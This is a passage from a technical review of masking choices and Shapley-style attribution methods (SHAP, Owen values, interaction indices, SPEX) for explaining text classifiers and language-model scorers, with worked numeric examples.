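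Sampling and deletion often give different scores. For RoBERTa's word scores, the correlation between the two methods was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence supports another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammar makes sense because deleting a word often changes whether the sentence is grammatical.

Sampling should suit whole phrases better than single words. A language model filling the gap in "completely blown ___" will nearly always produce "away", so "away" would score about zero. If the method removes "blown away" together, the model has to fill the gap with something else, such as "bored", and the idiom can get a meaningful score.

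### The mask in the SHAP library

SHAP's theory describes an average over replacements, but the library's standard text tool uses only one replacement. According to SHAP's documentation, the tool inserts the mask token from the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), or "..." if the tokenizer has no mask token.

The `collapse_mask_token` setting controls whether a run of masked tokens becomes a single marker. If the marker is "...", masking the last two words of "The film is not good" gives "The film is ..." with the setting on and "The film is ... ..." with it off. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, an example that uses GPT-2, turns the setting on and uses "..." as the mask.

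Collapsing adjacent markers into one makes the masked text look more natural, but it also makes the text's length depend on which words are masked. Masking ten adjacent words leaves one marker, while masking every other word in a 20-word review leaves ten. The dots can also convey sentiment. "The film is ..." looks like the start of a polite complaint, and a sentiment model may well score it as one.

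### Tests on BERT and RoBERTa

The standard comparison of masks for this generation of models comes from *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, a 2021 paper by Hase, Xie and Bansal. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds on film reviews and on SNLI's sentence pairs. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, removed them in five different ways, and measured accuracy. All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal.

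The best accuracy came from the mask token and from an attention mask, which leaves the token in place but stops the rest of the network from using it. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on film reviews, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. Words sampled from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, which is surprising because sampling is designed to produce realistic text. But accuracy may be an unfair test of sampling, because a fluent replacement such as "wonderful" can change the review's meaning and so lower accuracy.

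Hase and colleagues reject the common complaint that, when masking lowers a model's score, nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliar input caused the drop. They argue that for a given trained model, the masking clearly caused it. They object instead that the model never learned what a mask means, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, whereas readers expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data.

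Their remedy was to add a heavily masked copy of each training text, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between masks. The remedy works well for someone still building a scorer, but it can't be used to explain an existing one, because retraining produces a different model.

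### Masks in large language models

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time, and they never learn to read a mask token. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences, keeping the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleting or replacing the rest. It then checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random set of the same size. Explanations based on the model's attention weights beat the random set 60% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but only 13% of the time when they were replaced with padding or an unknown-word token. Ties count as losses in this test, so the lower figure may mean that GPT-2 gave much the same output for every masked text. Anyone applying EI's zeros to an autoregressive model should check for this first.

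Given this result, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) seems too optimistic in stating that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) limits the claim to diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens throughout a text. But *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that even in the diffusion model LLaDA, appending extra masks to the input lowered performance by up to 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for a string of dots.

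Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment compared deleting tokens with replacing them with tokens from other texts, using seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the attention-based explanation beat 86% of random sets under deletion but only 43% under replacement. On long film reviews, it beat 71% under deletion and 92% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs, the figure was 77% under both methods. These tests keep only a fifth of the text, so the choice of method is likely to affect SHAP more than EI's short phrases.

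Other recent work tries to limit the distortion that masking causes. *COFT* (2026) replaces a phrase of k tokens with k copies of a marker, so later tokens keep their positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the removed tokens for a similar reason. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains predictions from tables written out as text. It deletes a whole entry such as "Age:50", because deleting a single token could leave a false value such as an age of 0. This risk is another reason to remove complete units.

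*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises using the same replacements for masked words when comparing attribution methods. In the proposal study, Maji and colleagues don't specify what SHAP replaced the masked words with, so the choice of replacement is another possible reason for EI's seven-point lead.

### When the scorer rewards length

Removing a long phrase also makes the text shorter, and human graders tend to give longer texts higher marks. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and human scores for 1,000 school essays. When 18 large language models scored the same essays from a rubric, the median correlation between length and score was 0.42. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, found that length alone predicted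 human scores better than any of the four small models they tested.

So the problem is probably worst for networks trained on human grades, such as those EI's developers explained, especially if the network also receives the word count. But using a rubric doesn't guarantee that a model avoids the problem. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a language model was less sensitive to length than human graders on one essay collection and more sensitive on another.

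Longer essays may also be better, so correlations don't show how much cutting words would lower a score. The effect of length is known exactly for one of Rangel and Davalos's own scorers, which adds 1.39 times the logarithm of the word count to a weighted average of language-model scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, cutting ten words from a typical 345-word essay lowers the score by 0.04 points through length alone, and cutting 50 lowers it by 0.22.

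SHAP can give length more credit than EI does. Suppose a scorer adds 30 points for length over the first 100 words and nothing after that. If EI deletes 11 words from a 150-word answer, the answer keeps all 30 points, so EI gives those words no credit for length. SHAP, with deletion as the mask, divides the 30 points equally among all 150 words, so the same 11 words get 2.2 points whatever they mean.

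Length can even reverse the sign of a phrase's score. In this invented example, a 150-word answer includes the sentence "Our nurses, many of whom missed several scheduled visits during the past year, call every member weekly." The model scores the answer from 0 to 100:

| Change to the 11 words after "nurses" | Score | Removal effect | As an EI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62 | | |
| delete them | 61 | +1 | +1.6% |
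| replace with "some of whom wear blue jackets when they travel to work" | 64 | −2 | −3.2% |

The admission about missed visits is an enabler (+1) when masked by deletion and a disabler (−2) when masked by neutral replacement. The results differ because a harmless clause of the same length adds 3 points to the model's score, and −2 + 3 = +1. A writer should therefore expect to lose 1 point by cutting the admission, but can gain 2 by replacing it with a harmless clause.

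When no neutral text is available, random cuts of the same length can serve as a control:

1. Remove the phrase and record the effect.
2. Remove 50 random runs with the same number of words from other parts of the text, one at a time and in the same way.
3. Subtract the average effect of the random runs from the effect of the phrase.

If the random cuts in the nurses example lower the score by 3 points on average, the adjusted effect is 1 − 3 = −2, the same as with the blue jackets. The spread of the random effects shows how far to trust this result. If 4 of the 50 random cuts lower the score by 1 point or less, Basu and Chakraborty's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / (1 + 50), or about 0.10, which is only weak evidence that the clause is worse than an ordinary stretch of the answer.

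Random runs of words carry meaning too, so in a strong answer, subtracting their effect removes more than the effect of length. They also tend to start or stop in the middle of a clause, and the broken grammar may lower the score by itself. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found that two language models lowered essay scores for grammar errors even when the prompt told them not to. If the phrase is a complete clause, the random runs should be complete clauses too.

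## Can Shapley methods score phrases and interactions?

SHAP can score phrases, and the SHAP library's default explainer for text works with groups of tokens. The simplest phrase score is the group Shapley value, which treats a phrase as one player but gives no scores to the words inside it. Owen values score both phrases and words by dividing the change in output among the phrases, then dividing each phrase's share among its words.

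### Owen values and the SHAP library's tree

A Shapley value averages over every order in which the words could be added, while an Owen value averages only over the orders that keep each phrase's words together. For example, if "not good" is a phrase, the Owen value leaves out any order that adds "but" between "not" and "good".

The earlier review with "not good" and "but" scores 50 with all three words masked and 41 with all three present, which leaves −9 points to divide. The library's `PartitionExplainer` passes these points down a tree:

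1. It splits the text into two branches, "not good" and "but". Each branch gets the average of its effect with the other branch masked and its effect with the other branch present. For "not good" the effects are −15 and −9, so the branch gets −12. For "but" they are 0 and +6, so it gets +3.
2. It splits "not good" into words and measures each word in four contexts, with the other word masked or present and "but" masked or present. Adding "good" changes the score by +20, +20, −13 and −7, an average of +5. The same calculation gives "not" −17.

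The two words add up to the phrase's −12, and the phrases add up to −9. A different tree divides the same −9 points differently:

| Tree | "not" | "good" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no groups (ordinary SHAP) | −16.5 | +5.5 | +2 |
| "not good" / "but" | −17 | +5 | +3 |
| "not" / "good but" | −15.5 | +5 | +1.5 |

The differences come only from the 6 points that require all three words. Any tree splits a two-word interaction equally, because the two words separate at some branch and each side gets half. So in the original two-word review, Owen values are the same as SHAP values, +3.5 and −18.5, and they also hide the negation. They do give the phrase its own score of −15, but that doesn't help a reader who sees only the word scores.

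The tree's main attraction is that it reduces the number of model runs. Each branching doubles the number of contexts, so a word four branchings down has 16. In a balanced tree for a 16-word review, every word is at that depth, and the calculation takes 172 model runs instead of 65,536. According to SHAP's documentation, the computation grows quadratically with the number of inputs. For a balanced tree of n words, where n is a power of two, the exact number of runs is 2(n² − 1)/3 + 2. A lopsided tree that splits off one word at a time loses this advantage because its deepest words are n − 1 branchings down, so the number of runs again grows exponentially.

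Even with quadratic growth, a 5,000-word proposal would need about 17 million runs, more than EI's exhaustive second stage. The explainer therefore lets users cap the number of runs. On long inputs, all the tokens in a cluster can get the same score.

According to the documentation, a group of correlated inputs always gets the credit it would get as a single unit. This is useful for pairs like "emergency department", where a model may rely on either word. But this holds only for groups that form a branch of the tree. Unless the user supplies a tree, the explainer takes one from the masker, the component that hides the tokens. The branches of that tree may not match the phrases a reader has in mind.

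### Phrases from a parser

Grammar is one source of better groups. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser to divide each sentence into constituents, which are nested grammatical units such as noun phrases. It then runs KernelSHAP once for each level of the parse, from single words up to whole sentences, masking each constituent as a unit.

Word-level and phrase-level scores can disagree when each level is run separately. In the review with "but", the word-level scores for "not" and "good" add up to −11, while the phrase-level score is −12. Owen values avoid this mismatch because they divide each phrase's score among its words.

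Mosca and colleagues timed three methods on a laptop, using 20 film reviews and a DistilBERT sentiment classifier:

| Method | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP (the library's tree method) | 2 seconds |
| GrammarSHAP | 183 seconds |
| KernelSHAP word scores, added up over constituents | 3,554 seconds |

GrammarSHAP was faster than KernelSHAP because it filled gaps with mask tokens, not because it used grammar. The KernelSHAP baseline filled gaps with words from a background set of other texts. Switching to mask tokens alone made the explainer 60 times faster, which is more than the whole speed difference between the two methods.

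The change to mask tokens also complicates the comparison of quality. Mosca and colleagues observed that GrammarSHAP identified both positive and negative passages in mixed reviews, while the summed KernelSHAP scores identified only passages that agreed with the overall prediction. They list this among the problems that mask tokens addressed, so the improvement may have little to do with constituents. They also judged quality only by looking at examples and acknowledge that the comparison needed quantitative tests.

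### From sentences down to words

To limit computation on long documents, *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) scores whole passages first. It then scores sentences only within passages that pass a threshold, and words only within sentences that pass one. It distributes credit from each level to the next using Owen-Winter values, which extend Owen values to more than two levels and allow a group to have any number of parts.

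The models answered questions from retrieved documents. For the 11-billion-parameter model T5-XXL, token-level explanations took 20.3 hours with ordinary Shapley sampling and 4.76 hours with the hierarchy at thresholds of 10%. Raising the thresholds to 30% cut this to 1.96 hours. Guessing the model's answer and then checking it in one step reduced the time further, to 1.10 hours.

The answers are text, so the method scores each token by how much it raises the probability of an answer and discards any reduction. This works for finding which passage led to the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but it would be a poor fit for a proposal scorer, whose users also want to find disablers. If the method kept negative effects, however, a paragraph whose praise and criticism cancel out could fall below the threshold and never be examined further.

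*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, which came second to human-made segments in the CafGa study. MExGen first turns the model's output into a number, such as the log-probability of the original answer. It then scores sentences, and finally the phrases or words in the most important sentences.

MExGen can use different scoring rules on the same units, which makes it one of the few tests that separate the rule from the unit. One rule, L-SHAP, averages over contexts as Shapley values do, but masks only units within a fixed distance of the one it is scoring. Another is leave-one-out, the closest relative of EI. A third, C-LIME, fits an additive formula to versions with only a few units masked. The researchers masked the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved. Higher numbers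 are better:

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

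With the same units, averaging over nearby contexts beat leave-one-out in four of the five rows, by at most 2.8 points, and tied in the fifth. This advantage is modest, and the test, which masks several units at once, probably favours averaging over leave-one-out, which masks only one at a time. Leave-one-out on sensible units also beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five rows, so the choice of units may matter about as much as the choice of rule.

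C-LIME, which is not a Shapley method, performed best overall. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought C-LIME explained the summaries better than L-SHAP did. There was no significant preference between sentence scores and a mixture of sentence and phrase scores, so finer detail may not always help.

### Phrases in financial text

Chen and Guo provide the clearest example of phrase-level Shapley values for a numeric output, FinBERT's sentiment score, which is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". They mask a phrase by replacing it with neutral wording, such as "financial statement" in place of "earnings". This avoids most of the damage that zeros and mask tokens cause.

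Replacing "strong" with "stable" in the example sentence about strong earnings lowers the sentence's score only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.87, but the Shapley value of "earnings" rises from 0.05 to 0.34, and "stable" gets only 0.57. "Stable" is vague without something to describe, so part of its effect depends on "earnings", and the Shapley method splits that part between the two words.

Phrase scores also helped diagnose a mistake. A second model, BART-Large-MNLI, sorted company descriptions into sectors. It gave a hedge fund that uses AI a 64% probability of being in technology and 14% of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology probability, while "quantitative investment management" added 0.11 to the finance probability and "trading strategies" added 0.06. Chen and Guo conclude that the model responds too weakly to some financial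 terms. This would have been harder to see with separate scores for "trading" and "strategies".

Their most useful example for comparing methods describes the lending company Upstart as "a leading AI lending marketplace". These are the sector model's probabilities for finance:

| Words included | Probability of finance |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.82 |
| "AI" and "lending" | 0.33 |

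The Shapley values are −0.31 for "AI" and +0.48 for "lending". They add up to the joint effect, 0.33 − 0.16 = +0.17, which is also the phrase's removal effect. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the words' separate effects:

0.33 − 0.03 − 0.82 + 0.16 = −0.36

So "lending" adds 0.66 to the probability without "AI" but only 0.30 with it. The two Shapley values and the phrase's +0.17 don't show this difference. For the technology class, the same four sentences give an interaction of only −0.07, so the words act almost independently.

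Much of the −0.36 interaction comes from measuring it in probabilities. "AI" can't lower a probability of 0.16 by much, but it can lower 0.82 by far more. In log-odds, the effect of "AI" is −1.8 without "lending" and −2.2 with it, so the interaction is only about −0.4, which is small compared with either effect. Interaction scores therefore need the same care as phrase scores, and for class probabilities they are worth calculating in both probabilities and log-odds.

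### Scores for pairs of words

Interaction indices score each word and each set of words, up to a maximum size that the analyst chooses. With a maximum of two, the scores for the "not good" review are its dividends: +20 for "good", −2 for "not" and −33 for the pair. The two leading indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, both give these scores because no interaction here is larger than the maximum. They differ in how they handle larger interactions. Tsai and colleagues point out that the usual axioms (linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom) single out one method for words but allow many for pairs.

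Shapley-Taylor shares each oversized interaction equally among the sets of the maximum size and leaves the smaller sets alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues made this rule an extra axiom. Faith-Shap instead chooses the scores that best predict the model's output on masked texts, using the same weights as KernelSHAP. In the review with "but", both have to place the 6 points that need all three words:

| Part | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
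|---|---|---|
| "good" | +20 | +19 |
| "not" | −2 | −3 |
| "but" | 0 | −1 |
| "not" and "good" | −31 | −30 |
| "not" and "but" | +2 | +3 |
| "good" and "but" | +2 | +3 |

Each column adds up to −9. Shapley-Taylor's single-word scores are simple because each is the word's effect with every other word masked. Faith-Shap gives "but" −1 although the word has no effect by itself. However, its scores better predict the model's output on the masked versions, with squared errors totaling 6 instead of 12.

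The indices can disagree much more sharply. Suppose a scorer gives a proposal one point if it mentions at least two of three required services. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this kind of majority rule to show the merits of Shapley-Taylor, which gives each pair of services 1/3 and each single service nothing. Faith-Shap gives each single service 1/3 and each pair nothing. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and both follow from their definitions. A pair score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model treats the words independently.

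An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, doesn't satisfy efficiency. It would give each of the three pairs in the "but" review 3 points, for a total of 9 instead of 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this inflation grows with the size of the interaction, which makes the scores hard to compare between texts.

The main obstacle for all of these indices is the amount of computation they need. Exact scores require the model's output on every masked version of the text, and a 5,000-word proposal has about 12.5 million word pairs, even without counting larger sets. Dhamdhere and colleagues first used integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words in each sentence, then calculated interactions only among those. This shortcut can miss words that matter only in combination. In one of their examples, "A" had almost no effect alone, but its interaction with "crisp" at the start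 of a review made up 48% of the total change in output.

### How SPEX searches for interactions

SPEX, the algorithm that reports "never fails" as a pair, builds a surrogate, a simpler formula that approximates the model's output on masked versions of one text. It assumes that a small number of interactions drive the output, so it doesn't have to list every possible one.

The surrogate uses a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. Each term has a fixed size and changes sign whenever one of its words goes from masked to unmasked. For the "not good" review, the formula starts from the average of the four outputs, 50.75, and has three terms:

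- "good": +1.75 if the word is present, −1.75 if it is masked
- "not": −9.25 if present, +9.25 if masked
- the pair: −8.25 if both words are present or both are masked, +8.25 if only one is present

With both words present, this gives 50.75 + 1.75 − 9.25 − 8.25 = 35, which is the model's score. The same method also gives the model's scores for the other three versions. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier terms to dividends because small errors in the model's outputs stay small in the Fourier terms, whereas calculating dividends can amplify them.

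The terms convert directly into other scores. Multiplying the pair's term, −8.25, by four gives the dividend, −33. Doubling the term for "good" gives its Shapley value, +3.5. In longer texts, terms for larger groups of words also contribute to a word's Shapley value, but only if the group has an odd number of words. A term for a pair has no effect on any Shapley value, which also explains why SHAP can give identical scores to models with and without negation.

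To find the large terms among an astronomical number of candidates, SPEX borrows from the error-correcting codes used in digital communications:

1. It generates a family of 256 masks in which the words switch on and off in linked patterns. These masks can't distinguish every term, so many terms add up in each of 256 bins. Because few terms are large, a bin often contains just one of them.
2. It repeats the family with certain words flipped from masked to unmasked or the reverse. A term changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of its words.
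3. The pattern of sign changes over many flips identifies the words in the term. SPEX chooses the flips according to a code, so it can recover the words even if some of the signs are wrong.
4. It subtracts the terms it has found, which may leave another large term alone in its bin, and repeats the search.

The SPEX experiments used three such families, which took 21,504 model runs for a text of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992 words. EI would need far fewer runs for a short text but far more for a long one: scoring every phrase would take only 210 runs for a 20-word review and about 500,000 for a 1,000-word one.

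### How well the surrogate predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested each surrogate on 10,000 new random masks per text. They reported R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average output. DistilBERT processed the film reviews, and a small Llama model answered questions that required arithmetic on a paragraph (DROP) or facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). The fifth column shows the better result from LIME and Banzhaf values, two methods that give each part of the text one number. Banzhaf values average a word's effect over all sets of the other words, weighting each set equally.

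| Dataset | Parts masked | Number of parts | SPEX | LIME or Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews | words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

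Interactions clearly matter in all three datasets. The gain is largest for HotpotQA questions with few sentences, where the answer depends on combining facts, and it shrinks to between 0.07 and 0.12 for the longest texts. SPEX is not unusually accurate on short texts, since an ordinary index that listed every interaction of up to three words reached 0.98 for reviews of 16 to 31 words.

The results in the SHAP column look very poor, but they come from a test that doesn't match what Shapley values are for. Uniformly random masks hide about half the words. In a 20-word review, such a mask has about a one in 524,000 chance of leaving in place all 19 words other than the one being scored, yet that context has a weight of one in 20 in the word's Shapley value. SHAP's additive formula must also match the model exactly on the full text and the fully masked text, even if this makes it less accurate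 on partly masked texts.

The "not good" review shows how much that requirement can affect R². SHAP's formula starts at 50, adds 3.5 for "good" and subtracts 18.5 for "not", and its R² over the four versions is 0.13. Starting at 58.25 with the same word scores raises R² to 0.57. Readers see the same explanation in both cases, so the difference in R² doesn't measure the quality of the word scores. LIME and Banzhaf values are therefore a fairer comparison for SPEX, although sampling error probably also contributed to SHAP's worst figures on long texts.

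The choice of masks also limits what a writer can conclude from a high R². Random masks of a 400-word review nearly always leave between 170 and 230 words. A surrogate built from them is not fitted to any nearly complete reviews, so its estimate of the effect of cutting one phrase is an extrapolation. Running the model once on the review without the phrase would be a sensible check.

Kang and colleagues include such a check in one of their examples. They altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. Llama 3.2 answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which mentions that the person at the lever hasn't stretched, while SHAP's scores for that part were mixed. Removing the whole sentence raised the accuracy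 to 20.8%. This removal, which is the kind EI performs on phrases, settled the question, but the interaction scores helped show where to try it.

SPEX can also find interactions between distant parts of a text. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary. EI can't isolate such a set because it scores only unbroken runs of text.

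### A cheaper search with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed only about a tenth as many to build equally accurate surrogates. Their method relies on the fact that when a set of words has a large interaction term, smaller sets of the same words usually do too. They tested this on 20 samples from sentiment analysis and image captioning. When they dropped one word from a set with one of the largest terms, the remaining set's term was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

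Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the model, and trains the trees to predict the output from which words remain. It then converts the trees exactly into Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms preserved the accuracy in the tasks where the researchers checked this.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO rather than SHAP, because SHAP had scored below zero on this kind of test. LASSO fits one number per part and pushes most of them to zero. Across four datasets (film reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned images), ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO, depending on the number of runs. LASSO stopped improving as the runs increased, as one would expect if the remaining error came from interactions. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only when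 it had many runs.

These results have the same problem with uniformly random masks, so they don't show a 15% to 25% advantage over Shapley values on the task Shapley values are designed for. In a separate test, closer to what an editor needs, each method chose a fixed number of parts to remove. Removing the parts ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by word-level methods.

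Boosted trees can fail when an interaction's smaller subsets have no effects of their own. They performed poorly in a simulation where only sets of five inputs mattered. Negation should be safer because the negating word usually has a large term of its own. In the "not good" review, the term for "not" is larger than the term for the pair.

### When the scores have to add up

Additivity matters most when a later step uses the scores as shares of a total. For example, a reward model assigns a single number to a language model's answer, and training uses that number to make better answers more likely. Rewarding each phrase separately requires dividing the number among the phrases. Group Shapley values and Owen values can do this exactly, whereas removal effects would count shared effects more than once. However, exact division doesn't correct errors in the reward model, so if the model overvalues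 a stock phrase, a Shapley method will give that phrase too much reward.

The table compares the methods and the computation they require for a 16-word review. Word SHAP and the interaction indices require less computation than the exact calculations listed if the analyst accepts sampling error.

| Method | Unit | Contexts averaged | Do the scores add up? | Words that are not adjacent | Runs of the model |
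|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EI | any run of words | one: the text as written, or as stage 1 left it | no | cannot mask them without the words between | 136, or up to 272 with stage 1 |
| Word SHAP | single word | every set of other words | yes | includes their interactions but does not show them | 65,536 |
| Group Shapley value | phrases the analyst chooses | every set of other phrases | yes, if one calculation covers the text | can put them in one group | 16 for four phrases |
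| Owen values | words and phrases in a tree | other branches fully present or fully masked | yes, at every level | can join them if the tree does | 172 with a balanced tree |
| Interaction indices | words and sets of words up to a chosen size | many; Shapley-Taylor scores smaller sets with all other words masked | yes, for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap | gives them a score of their own | 65,536, or 21,504 to estimate them with SPEX |
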